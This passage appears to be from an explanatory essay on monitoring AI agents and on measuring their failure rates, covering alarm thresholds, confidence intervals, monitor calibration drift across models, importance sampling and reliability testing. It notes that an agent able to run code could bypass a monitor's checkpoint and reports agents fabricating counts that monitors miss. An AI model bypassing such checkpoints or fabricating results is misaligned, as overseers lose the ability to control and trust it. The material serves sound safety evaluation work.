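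The monitor's position depends on what it must observe and when it must act. In the financial firm, the trading agent might take the same steps whether or not the advisory agent had read the deal data, and a monitor that watches only the trading agent would not detect the difference. It needs a record shared across both agents, which Kaptein and colleagues include in their design. A monitor that checks complete logs after the event may detect every violation, but it cannot recall an email that has already been sent. To prevent an irreversible action, the monitor has to check it after the agent proposes it and before it is executed.

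That conclusion identifies where a monitor is needed, but an organisation may be unable to put one there. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a company using someone else's agent service may receive logs but have no way to interrupt the agent. They also concede that an agent able to write and run code could in principle bypass the checkpoint. A constructed trace cannot establish whether a particular agent would do so.

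### Invention and plausibility

Although made-up episodes can't establish how agents behave, they can disprove claims about rules, because a counterexample is valid wherever it comes from. Similarly, programmers invent many of the inputs they use to test software, and a program that crashes on an invented date still has a bug.

Readers can find errors in invented examples, which suggests that the examples have content. Catapang describes a customer support chatbot that recommends refunds in 65 percent of cases for one group of customers and 55 percent for another, a difference of 0.10. Catapang writes that a rule triggered by any difference greater than 0.1 would flag this result, but the difference is exactly 0.1, so the rule as written would not flag it. The error is tiny, and finding it required no experiment. A developer implementing the rule would have to decide whether a difference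 of exactly 0.1 counts as a breach, and readers can see that question in the example before anyone depends on the answer.

The opposite mistake is to think that a plausible episode is evidence enough. Detail makes a story easier to believe, yet adding an event to a story can never make the whole more probable:

$$P(A \wedge B) \leq P(A).$$

The missed shift handover makes the medical trace seem more realistic, but episodes with both unsafe advice and a missed handover cannot be more common than episodes with unsafe advice.

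Careful screening does not remove this problem. Poudyal admitted a scenario only if it scored at least 12 out of 16 across eight criteria, including evidence base and plausibility, with no zeros. Every scenario in the final set scored 15 or 16. Poudyal nevertheless says that passing the screen shows that a scenario follows the protocol, not that it has predictive validity, and that scenarios are meant to challenge assumptions rather than forecast. This caution is warranted, particularly because the same researcher built the scenarios and coded the results.

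Plausibility is still useful for deciding which gaps to close first. Any finite set of rules probably has countless gaps, most involving events no one needs to worry about. Poudyal tied the scenarios to 27 sources on what AI systems can do now or may soon do. That gives a university some reason to write rules for an AI delegate that attends a student's classes before it writes rules for less plausible cases.

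## What the thresholds in a trace mean

For each of three alarms in the published traces, Mirto and colleagues define a measure, give its value in the episode and set a limit that the value crosses.

| Measure | Definition | Window | Value in the trace | Example limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence freshness interval | Time from the data's timestamp to the decision that uses them | One decision | 105 minutes (medical) | At most 60 minutes | Block |
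| Unsafe-action rate | Unsafe actions divided by all actions executed or recommended | Rolling, typically 10 to 100 steps | 2 of 25, or 0.08 (industrial) | At most 0.02 | Escalate |
| Coordination success rate | Handoffs completed without conflict, deadlock or timeout, divided by handoffs attempted | The session or deployment period | 10 of 11, or 0.91 (highway) | At least 0.95 | Flag |

All three limits are example values. Mirto and colleagues say that the limits are neither empirical results nor recommendations for real deployments. They also invented the values compared with these limits. Comparing 0.08 with 0.02 therefore shows how the rule works, but not whether 0.02 is a sensible limit for a motor drive.

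The measures also have weaknesses that a better limit would not fix. A recent laboratory result can be wrong, while a patient's date of birth stays valid for life, so a freshness limit has to depend on what the data are for. To calculate an unsafe-action rate, someone has to decide which actions were unsafe and by what rule, and two people may disagree. The rate also depends on what counts as an action. The rate in the industrial trace covers only recommendations about the drive's settings. If it had also included 75 harmless look-ups from the same session, it would have fallen from 2 in 25 to 2 in 100, which does not exceed the limit.

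### One failure in a short window

In a window of 25 actions, one unsafe action gives a rate of 4 percent, twice the 2 percent limit, so the rule allows no unsafe actions in a window of that size. The window must contain at least 50 actions for the limit to allow one.

This is hard on an agent that performs exactly at the limit. If each action has a 0.02 chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe action in 25 is

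$$1 - 0.98^{25} \approx 0.40.$$

The agent would breach the limit in about 40 percent of such windows even though its long-run rate is acceptable. The same calculation for other rates, and for a window of 100 actions, shows how much a longer window helps.

| True unsafe-action rate | Chance of a breach in 25 actions (one or more unsafe) | Chance of a breach in 100 actions (three or more unsafe) |
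|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22% | 8% |
| 0.02 | 40% | 32% |
| 0.08 | 88% | 99% |

The longer window is much better at distinguishing a good agent from a bad one, but a repair session may end before the agent has made 100 recommendations. A rolling window is also difficult to use because it gives the agent many chances to breach. Over 100 actions, an agent with a true rate of 0.02 has an 87 percent chance of breaching the 25-action limit at some point.

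The industrial trace has only six steps, so it does not show most of the 25 recommendations. Unless both unsafe recommendations came at step 3, the first had already pushed the rate above 0.02 and should have triggered an earlier escalation, but none appears in the trace.

The coordination limit works the same way. With fewer than 20 handoffs, a single failure brings the success rate below 0.95, and the highway agent's 0.91 comes from one late handoff in 11. If the same delay had followed nineteen good handoffs, the rate would have been exactly 0.95 and the monitor would not have raised an alert, though the fog and the obstruction on the road would have been just as dangerous. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 0.95 would have at least one failure in 43 percent of sessions with 11 independent handoffs.

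Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to setting alarms on reliability targets for online services, describes the same problem in a system that receives ten requests an hour. One failed request makes the hourly error rate 10 percent, which immediately alerts an engineer if the target is 99.9 percent success. The guide suggests using longer windows, combining related services, or setting a target that reflects the harm of one failure. However, combining services can hide the complete failure of a small one. A highway operator that pooled handoffs from every road could likewise miss one road where they always fail.

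Another option is to stop calculating a rate per window. *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures* describes the g chart, which hospitals can use to plot the number of anaesthetic cases between failures to meet a standard. The count does not restart each month, so the chart may reveal a change sooner than a monthly percentage. For the drive agent, a plant could plot the number of recommendations between unsafe ones. Gaps of 60, 45 and then 3 would be a clear warning, and the plant would not have to choose a window.

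### Moving the freshness limit

If the hospital changed its freshness limit from 60 to 120 minutes, the monitor at step 1 would no longer block the agent, because the panel in the medical trace is 105 minutes old. The other four alarms in that trace would remain because none of them depends on the panel's age. The alarms in the other two traces would also remain, because the industrial monitor compares software versions and the highway map has its own limit, which the trace does not give.

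The new limit removes only one of the fifteen alarms, but that alarm was the only one that paused the medical episode before the dangerous step. The patient and the agent are unchanged, but the first response now comes at step 2, where the consistency check only flags the agent's classification. The agent then continues to step 3 without waiting for a new panel. Steps 2 and 3 are also no longer counterfactual, because nothing has paused the episode.

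Neither limit is obviously right. If a ward takes blood once a day and nobody can order an extra test quickly, a 60-minute limit would block medication advice for about 23 hours out of 24, and a 120-minute limit for about 22. Staff would soon learn to override either one. On a ward where a patient's kidneys are failing rapidly, even an hour might be too long. To choose a limit, a clinician would need to know how fast the result can change, how much a change would affect the dose and how long a new test takes, none of which is in the trace.

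### Deciding about an action and estimating a rate

An engineer who sees an unsafe-action rate of 0.08 might want to know either whether to stop the agent's current recommendation or how often the agent makes unsafe recommendations in the long run. Mirto and colleagues insist on treating these as separate questions.

The decision to stop an action should depend on hazard analysis, the study of what could go wrong and how serious it would be. If a recommendation would take the drive outside its safe range, the monitor should block it immediately, even if the agent's previous thousand recommendations were faultless. Google similarly says that an alarm based on errors comes too late for valuable requests that nobody can retry.

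The long-run rate is a matter of statistical inference, and 25 actions reveal little about it. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 percent of repeated samples. For $k$ unsafe actions out of $n$, with $\hat{p} = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

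For 2 out of 25, the interval has a midpoint of 0.136 and extends 0.114 on each side, from about 0.02 to 0.25. The session is therefore compatible with an agent that acts unsafely anywhere from once in 45 actions to once in four.

The more familiar textbook formula gives 0.08 plus or minus 0.106, a range that includes negative rates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such formulas on simulated evaluations of language models. With 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time, and with smaller samples they contained it even less often. For small samples, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no outcomes.

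Whether the interval for the agent's true rate includes the example limit of 0.02 depends on the method used to calculate it. The lower end of the Wilson interval is 0.022, just above the limit. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues consider too wide in practice, runs from 0.01 to 0.26 and includes the limit. The Wilson interval alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the true rate is over the limit.

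A bigger problem is that both methods assume the 25 actions are independent and equally likely to be unsafe, which is rarely true of actions within a session. In the industrial trace, one outdated copy of the drive's settings could lead to several unsafe recommendations in a row. Two failures with the same cause are closer to one piece of evidence than to two. Mirto and colleagues therefore call their interval optimistic, meaning too narrow.

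A standard correction shows how much this can matter. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, uses it for observations that come in groups, such as the scores of pupils in the same classroom. If each group has $m$ observations and the correlation between observations in a group is $\rho$, then $n$ observations are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If the drive agent's 25 recommendations formed one group with a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about seven independent recommendations, and the Wilson interval would widen to roughly 0.01 to 0.44. The true correlation in a real session could be higher or lower.

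In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), language models played games in repeated trials that shared a prompt and a history. For individual models, intervals that accounted for this grouping were a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals.

Looking at a window only because its alarm has sounded also creates a selection effect, since such windows contain more failures than average and their rates overstate the agent's usual rate. Mirto and colleagues suggest using a limit such as 0.02 to spot trends and to decide when an agent needs human attention or renewed validation, but not as the only trigger for a block.

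### Calibrating a limit on recorded runs

To calibrate a limit, engineers apply it to recorded runs and count its mistakes. A false block stops an acceptable action, while a miss lets an unacceptable one through. For a freshness limit of $\ell$ minutes, the two error rates could be

$$\text{false blocks} = P(\text{age} > \ell \mid \text{a new panel would not change the advice}),$$

$$\text{misses} = P(\text{age} \leq \ell \mid \text{a new panel would change the advice}).$$

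Raising $\ell$ from 60 to 120 can't increase false blocks or reduce misses. Recorded runs would show how much each changes, provided that someone had established what a new panel would have shown. The hospital would still have to choose between fewer false blocks and fewer misses.

A false-alarm limit that looks strict for a single step can still interrupt many healthy episodes. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how false alarms accumulate over a task in monitors that read a language model's internal activity. If a monitor has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 40 percent of healthy ten-step episodes.

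Calibration also requires enough independent runs. Gao calculates that engineers need at least 59 healthy cases to set a 5 percent false-alarm limit with 95 percent confidence. Many steps from a few episodes are a poor substitute for independent runs. Noonan found that 1,000 scores drawn from whole documents were equivalent to only about 621 independent scores for setting a cutoff at the 95th percentile, and about 217 for a cutoff at the median. The same recordings can therefore be enough to set one limit but not another.

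A well-calibrated threshold can still fail when conditions change. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, with a false-alarm limit of 5 percent. When the machines used for calibration resembled those in service, the monitor wrongly escalated an average of 2.1 to 3.4 percent of a healthy machine's readings. When the machines in service switched between operating conditions that were absent from the calibration data, the average rose to 4.0 percent, and one repetition reached 6.1 percent. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a more serious failure in a detector of whether a model is complying with a request. A threshold set for 5 percent false alarms in one subject area produced a median of 7 percent in others, but 26 to 31 percent at the 95th percentile of the subject pairs tested.

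Changing the model can have a similar effect. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) used six models in turn to decide when an assistant should offer help. The threshold that kept false alarms at 2 percent varied more than threefold across the models.

### A monitor that lost its calibration

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tests in detail how an agent monitor performs outside the setting where its designer calibrated it. At each step, the monitor reads a numerical summary of the agent's output, the model's uncertainty about its own words, and details such as which tool ran and how long it took. It learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's readings. Each prediction error adds to a running score, so either one large error or a series of small ones can trigger an alarm.

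Dubey sets the monitor's alarm threshold without examples of failure, using the highest score from each run in a separate set of healthy runs. For a false-alarm limit of 5 percent, 95 percent of those scores fall below the threshold. The study includes 2,823 episodes, and in most of the tests Dubey deliberately introduced the failures, for example by corrupting a tool's results or making the agent repeat itself.

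Dubey calibrated the monitor on agents running the model Qwen2.5 7B and then applied it to agents running Llama 3.1 8B, with matched tasks, tools and planted failures. The monitor raised false alarms on 75 percent of healthy runs. Its AUROC, the chance that a failed run scores higher than a healthy one, was 0.527, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When Dubey recalibrated it on the Llama agent's own runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885.

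Moving the threshold could not have produced that recovery, because AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks runs, regardless of the threshold. Recalibration here meant relearning what a healthy run looks like, so a company that replaces the model inside its agent may need to collect new healthy runs and refit the monitor before it can trust any of the alarms. Dubey also moved the monitor to a smaller model from the Qwen family, and its performance again fell to chance. That result is harder to interpret because the monitor reached only 0.556 even after recalibration, so the smaller model's failures may be hard to detect.

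The monitor failed differently on AFTraj-2K, a dataset from another research group. Dubey tested it on 1,882 trajectories, 771 of which were failures. Its AUROC was 0.745, so it still ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well. But with its alarm budget set at 5 percent, it caught only 4.8 percent of the failures, about what an alarm sounding at random on 5 percent of runs would catch.

This is largely because the monitor needs several steps to accumulate evidence. In 61 percent of the failed runs, the episode ended within three steps of the first error. Of the 53 failures that continued for at least nine steps, the monitor caught about half. On a second outside dataset, ATBench, it had a similar AUROC of 0.779 but caught 31 percent of unsafe runs. A good AUROC is therefore a poor guide to how many failures an alarm will catch. Gao found that, at its 5 percent setting, a monitor with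 an AUROC of 0.92 detected none of 38 cases containing an unsafe attempt.

The monitors did worst on organic failures, which arise without a tester planting them. Dubey ran 30 episodes at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, and 11 of them failed. The monitors caught one of three fabricated counts. Their AUROC on the organic failures was between 0.31 and 0.42, so they tended to score failed runs lower than healthy ones. Even after Dubey recalibrated them for the higher temperature, they raised false alarms on 36 percent of healthy runs.

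Eleven failures are too few to show whether the monitors are worse than chance or simply no better than chance on such failures. Dubey planned a larger study of fabrication and specified in advance that it would need at least 10 examples. The 55 new episodes contained only two fabrications, so Dubey made no claim about detection. There are many more results from planted failures, but they don't show that a monitor would work on the failures an agent produces by itself.

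Seven of the 11 organic failures were silent aborts, in which the agent stopped without giving an answer. A five-line program caught all seven by checking whether the final step was empty or only a tool call, and it raised no false alarms in the 30 episodes. Dubey also wrote a check that recalculates an agent's stated total from the results its tools returned. On one set of runs, it caught 60 percent of failures and raised no false alarms on 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54 percent and raised 11 false alarms. Dubey had designed the check after looking at failures in those runs, so the fairer test is a later set of 120 episodes, where it caught 54 percent of failures, again with no false alarms. Neither program has a threshold to calibrate, but the second works only when the correct total can be calculated from data the agent has already received.

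## Why a constructed trace gives no failure rate

Dubey could report that a check caught 54 percent of failures because an agent had run 120 times and some of those runs had failed. The medical trace contains only one episode, which goes wrong. It doesn't support even a rough estimate of how often the agent fails, and adding a hundred more constructed traces would not change that.

### The two unknowns in a failure rate

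For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues define the probability of failure per scenario. Let $I(x)$ be 1 if the car fails in situation $x$ and 0 if it does not, and let $Op(x)$ be the probability that situation $x$ occurs in use, which is the operational profile. The failure probability is then the sum over every situation the car could meet:

$$\theta = \sum_x I(x)\,Op(x).$$

Zhao and colleagues use an integral because speeds and distances vary continuously, but the idea is the same. An agent may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, so for agents it is better to read $I(x)$ as the chance of failing in situation $x$.

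Suppose 70 percent of the household assistant's requests are reminders and 30 percent are bookings, and one booking in fifty follows a recent calendar change. If the assistant mishandles all of those bookings and nothing else, it fails on 0.6 percent of requests. For a busier owner, one booking in five might follow a recent change, and the same assistant would fail on 6 percent. The failure rate is ten times higher only because the difficult situation comes up ten times as often.

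An executed test puts the agent into one situation and gives one value of $I(x)$, or one random draw from it if the agent's behaviour varies. A constructed trace gives no value of $I(x)$, because no agent acted and the trace's author wrote the failure. Neither gives $Op(x)$. As Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987) write in *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, "The statistics come from the usage of the software", not from its intrinsic properties.

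A single trace has no definite frequency, because the frequency depends on which details matter, and the trace doesn't specify which. Zhao and colleagues distinguish concrete scenarios, which fix every value, from logical scenarios, which give ranges. A renal panel that is exactly 105 minutes old, with this patient and this message, will probably never occur again, but panels more than 60 minutes old may occur every day.

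Still, a trace can suggest what to measure. Without deploying an agent, a hospital could use its records to count how often a renal panel is more than an hour old when someone makes a medication decision. It could then run the agent on such cases to see how often the agent fails. Those two measurements would provide part of the failure rate calculation, and both would come from outside the trace.

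### Five defects in a row

The medical trace contains five defects, $D_1$ to $D_5$. The probability that all five occur in one episode is

$$P(D_1)\,P(D_2 \mid D_1)\cdots P(D_5 \mid D_1,\ldots,D_4).$$

Each factor is the chance of the next defect given the earlier ones. The trace does not determine any of these factors, and modest changes in them change the product enormously. The last column of the table assumes a service that handles 1,000 episodes a day.

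| Chance of each defect, given those before it | Chance of the whole episode | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | Once in 100 days |
| 0.3 | 0.0024 | 2 a day |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 31 a day |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 590 a day |

All four rows are compatible with the same trace. Five things going wrong together need not be rare, because the defects may be related. If a hurried integration left the agent with old data, poor logs and an unreliable link to the nurses' queue, the later factors could be close to 1.

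A hospital most needs to know the rate of unsafe advice. Even an exact value of the product for the five-part episode would give only a lower bound on that rate.

### Correcting a test suite for how often things happen

Executed tests can contribute to a rate if the tester knows how the tested situations relate to real use. Zhao and colleagues divide the possible situations into groups. If group $i$ makes up a share $Op_i$ of real use, and the system fails in a fraction $\theta_i$ of that group, then

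$$\theta = \sum_i \theta_i\,Op_i.$$

Suppose a tester suspects that stale data are a problem for the medical agent, and so runs it 200 times, half of them with stale data. The agent fails in 40 of the 100 stale runs and none of the 100 fresh ones. In real use, stale data occur once in 1,000 cases.

| | Stale data | Fresh data | Whole suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Failures | 40 | 0 | 40 |
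| Share of the suite | 50% | 50% | |
| Share of real use | 0.1% | 99.9% | |

The suite's failure rate is 40 out of 200, or 20 percent. Weighting each group by its share of real use gives $0.001 \times 0.40 + 0.999 \times 0 = 0.0004$, or 0.04 percent. The 20 percent figure accurately describes the suite, but it is 500 times too high as an estimate of the failure rate in use.

The lower figure is not reassuring either, because a hundred fresh runs without a failure are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 2.95 percent on fresh data. Since fresh data make up nearly all real use, the upper bound on the overall rate is also near 3 percent, more than 70 times the estimate. The stale runs barely affect this bound, because failing on all stale data would add only 0.1 percentage points. The tester would need about 7,500 fresh runs without a failure to show that failures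 on fresh data contribute no more than 0.04 percent.

So the tester has learned a lot about stale data, which the agent clearly handles poorly, and little about the ordinary cases that largely determine the failure rate. The 200 runs may have been well used if the aim was to find something to fix, but they were a bad way to estimate that rate.

The estimate also depends on stale data occurring in one case in 1,000. On a ward with a slow laboratory, where one case in ten involved stale data, the same 200 runs would give an estimate of 4 percent.

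### Importance sampling

The general form of this correction is importance sampling, in which a tester deliberately draws too many risky situations and then weights each result to undo the distortion. If the tester draws situation $x$ with probability $q(x)$, the estimate from $N$ runs is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{Op(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,I(x_i).$$

In the example, each stale run has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$ and each fresh run a weight of $0.999/0.5 = 1.998$. Forty failures with a weight of 0.002 add up to 0.08, and dividing by 200 again gives 0.0004, or 0.04 percent. This estimate is fragile because each fresh run has such a large weight. One failure among them would have raised it to about 1 percent.

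In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use the method to check sets of starting conditions that a simplified model classes as safe. In one test, a car must brake behind another. They calculated the safe set assuming the car could brake at 8 m/s², then tested it with braking of only 3 m/s². The failures lay near the edge of the set, so random tests would mostly have missed them. They used a program to search for the region where failures seemed likely, then sampled that region heavily. Their bound on the failure probability approached the true value faster than the bound from ordinary random sampling.

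They always draw some tests from the ordinary distribution of situations, not just from the risky region, which keeps any single weight from becoming huge. If half the tests come from the ordinary distribution, no weight can exceed 2. The mix also protects against a poor guess about where the failures are, since some tests still reach situations outside that region.

Weighted results need their own confidence bounds, because the usual formulas based on failure counts no longer apply. Dietrich and colleagues derive such a bound, but it is loose when there are few runs. If the tester of the medical agent had drawn the 200 situations at random from an equal mix of stale and fresh cases and got the same results, their formula would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 9 percent at 95 percent confidence. The formula has an advantage only with much larger samples.

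*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, a plain-language account of the same work from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, lists what the final bound depends on. The ordinary distribution of situations has to be appropriate, the statistical conditions have to hold, and the simulator has to resemble the real system well enough. DNV considers a conditional bound worth having as long as its conditions are explicit and open to challenge.

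A constructed trace cannot be used in this calculation. The author chose the episode because it was instructive and did not draw it from a distribution, so $q(x)$ has no known value. Setting $q(x)$ to 1, on the grounds that the author was certain to write this episode, would give every other episode a probability of 0. Importance sampling requires $q(x)$ to be above 0 wherever a failure could occur in real use, because no weight can make up for situations the tester would never draw. The other two terms are also missing, since nobody has measured $Op(x)$ and the author supplied $I(x)$.

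Writing more traces does not produce a failure rate. If an author writes 100 episodes and 60 end badly, the 60 percent reflects the author's choices. If a language model generates 100,000 episodes, they have a sampling distribution of sorts, but it reflects what the model tends to write, and nobody knows how that relates to what happens on a ward.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose instead that a company runs its agent many times on situations drawn from real use and sees no failures. If the true failure probability were $p$, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure would be $(1-p)^n$. To claim at 95 percent confidence that the rate is below $p$, the company needs this chance to be at most 0.05, which gives

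$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Claimed upper limit on the failure rate | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

Gao's figure of 59 healthy cases for a 5 percent false-alarm limit comes from the same arithmetic. Dubey's recalculation check raised no false alarms on 63 healthy runs, but the arithmetic shows that its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6 percent.

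If one run failed, the company would need about 47,400 runs instead of 29,956 to claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

Here, "95 percent confidence" means that an agent with a failure rate of $p$ or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that this agent has a 95 percent chance of having a failure rate below $p$. That chance also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the test.

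Running an agent 30,000 times may be feasible. If each episode takes ten minutes and 100 copies run at once, the whole test takes about two days. The conditions behind the formula are harder to meet. Littlewood (2005), in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, names two: test data that are statistically representative of operational use, and a reliable way to recognise a failed output. For the medical agent, the second could mean a clinician judging 30,000 pieces of advice. The runs also have to be independent, so 30,000 variations on 50 patients would not be enough. The agent, including its prompt, has to stay the same throughout.

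Clean records are also a weak basis for predicting the future. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer with no prior beliefs about a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for a further $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After running for 1,000 hours without failing, the program has a 91 percent chance of running another 100 hours without failing, but only a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000. By this reasoning, a hospital that has used an agent for a year without trouble has a 50 percent chance of trouble the next year.

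### Rates too low to test

For the most critical systems, measuring the failure rate by testing would take impractically long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA's Langley Research Center, discusses systems such as aircraft controls, which may need a failure probability of no more than one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. That corresponds to about ten billion hours between failures. A test of one copy that stopped at the first failure would last 1,141,550 years on average. With 10,000 copies running side by side, it would still last 114 years, and one failure would give a very poor estimate.

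Butler and Finelli also examine two apparent shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. They did this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as its programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes. But failures would by then be so rare that finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

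The other is to combine several imperfect components and multiply their failure probabilities. This works only if the components fail independently, as separate pieces of hardware sometimes do. Programs written by different teams to the same specification tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program, run on a million test inputs, failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that testing cannot establish independence at very low failure rates, since two programs could run for 100 years without a joint failure and still fail together a thousand times more often than multiplying their failure probabilities would imply.

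A reader might multiply miss rates in the same way for the constructed traces, because each shows several monitors watching one episode. If five monitors each missed one bad episode in ten, independently of one another, all five would miss the same episode only once in 100,000 bad episodes. But if they all rely on the same faulty log, they could all miss the same one in ten.

These results concern extreme requirements, and testing can still establish some useful failure rates. Littlewood notes that the main protection system of the Sizewell nuclear reactor in Britain had a requirement of only one failure per 1,000 demands. Butler and Finelli show that testing becomes feasible for a system that acts rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it even to their one-in-a-billion requirement would take only 16 days.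 Many agents act far less often than a flight controller, which makes about ten decisions a second. An agent that handles refunds may need a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and it is reasonable to ask its developer for 3,000 representative runs.

### Adding prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, perhaps from years of experience with a similar product or a detailed analysis of its code. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns probabilities across all possible values of the failure rate, and few people can justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of belief. It uses the prior distribution that fits this statement and gives the least support to the claim being assessed.

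Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of an assessor who is 75 percent confident, before testing, that a system fails on no more than 1 in 100,000 demands. The assessor wants to claim a rate of no more than 1 in 10,000. In the worst case consistent with this belief, there is a 75 percent chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 and a 25 percent chance that it is just above 1 in 10,000. Write $c$ for the prior confidence, $\epsilon$ for the better rate and $b$ for the claimed limit. After $n$ failure-free tests, the confidence in the claim is

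$$\frac{c\,(1-\epsilon)^n}{c\,(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-c)(1-b)^n}.$$

The Bayesian calculation reaches 95 percent confidence after about 20,500 tests, compared with 29,956 for the calculation without prior belief. An assessor who started with 50 percent confidence would need about 32,700 tests, so prior belief does not always reduce the number required. The two 95 percent figures also differ in meaning, since the Bayesian one is a degree of belief about this particular system.

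This only partly answers Butler and Finelli. It saves a third of the tests in the example but does not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing begins.

The starting belief needs its own evidence, and a constructed trace is poor evidence for it. If the trace led the engineers to add a useful monitor, that is some reason to think better of the agent, but the trace gives no grounds for a starting belief of 75 percent rather than 40 percent.

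The method also assumes that the tests come from the operational profile and, in its basic form, that their results are independent. When Salako and Zhao allow for some doubt about independence, confidence in the claim rises as failure-free tests accumulate, reaches a peak and then falls. A very long clean record becomes suspicious because the tests may all have been too easy, or the people checking the results may have missed the failures. Confidence does not fall this way if the assessor has reason to think the software might contain no faults. That is conceivable for a simple reactor protection system, but Salako and Zhao rule it out for self-driving cars, whose software relies on imperfect machine learning. The same reasoning applies to an agent built on a language model.

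Newer work by the same research group adds two warnings. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the method's worst-case belief for one claim is not the worst case for another, so an assessor cannot reuse one cautious prior for different claims. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a car's safety monitor that can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. If the log records that the monitor was wrong but not how, even an assessor trying to be cautious may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. An agent's log that lists "monitor errors" without separating false blocks from misses would have the same weakness.

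### Many faults, few failures

Constructed traces cannot measure an agent's failure rate, but they probably lower it if each trace exposes a gap and someone closes it. The reduction from each trace may be very small.

The best-known evidence comes from Edward Adams of IBM, who traced failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used software products to the faults that caused them. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, summarise his data by how often a typical user would encounter each fault.

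| Faults, by average time between failures for one user | Share of all fixes | Share of the failures users would see |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 or 1,580 years | 61.6% | 2.9% |
| 500 to 15.8 years | 37.0% | 43.3% |
| 5 or 1.58 years | 1.4% | 53.7% |

On average, fixing one of the most frequent faults prevented about 800 times as many failures as fixing one of the rarest. A team could have made more than 60 percent of the repairs and prevented only 3 percent of the failures users experienced.

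Later authors often misstate the finding slightly. Littlewood, in his 2005 lecture, and Zhao and colleagues both say that more than 60 percent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs". In Cobb and Mills's table, that class contains 33.4 percent of the faults, which matches the "about one third" that Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993. The share exceeds 60 percent only when the 1,580-year class is included. The lesson is the same either way, and Littlewood adds that these products were acceptably reliable despite containing thousands of such faults.

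A person who writes a trace can't know whether the gap it shows would cause a failure once a week or once in 5,000 years. There is some reason to expect the rare kind, because an episode with five defects makes a better illustration than an agent that repeatedly misreads dates.

Cobb and Mills conclude that testing a program according to its actual use is about 20 times as effective as trying to cover every path through its code. That figure assumes that coverage testing finds rare and frequent faults equally easily. Zhao and colleagues show that neither approach is always better. If failures are concentrated in a kind of situation that seldom arises in use, tests aimed at each kind of situation will find them sooner than random sampling. If that kind of situation is common, spreading tests evenly wastes most of them on other situations.

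Adams's data also measure how often faults cause failures, not how much harm they do. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years of use will appear about twice a year across 10,000 installations. Fixing it isn't urgent if it makes a report print badly, but if it restarts a motor drive outside its safe range, an engineer would be right to fix it before many of the more common faults.

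## Running real agents in invented situations

To test step 3 of the medical trace, a hospital could invent a patient and have a real agent handle the case. It would load a fictional chart with a fresh renal panel, send the patient's message and check whether the agent alerted a clinician. If the agent failed to do so in 12 of 50 runs, the hospital could estimate $I(x)$, the chance of failure in that situation, at 24%. The runs would not help it estimate $Op(x)$, the chance of that situation arising in use, because the hospital chose the patient.

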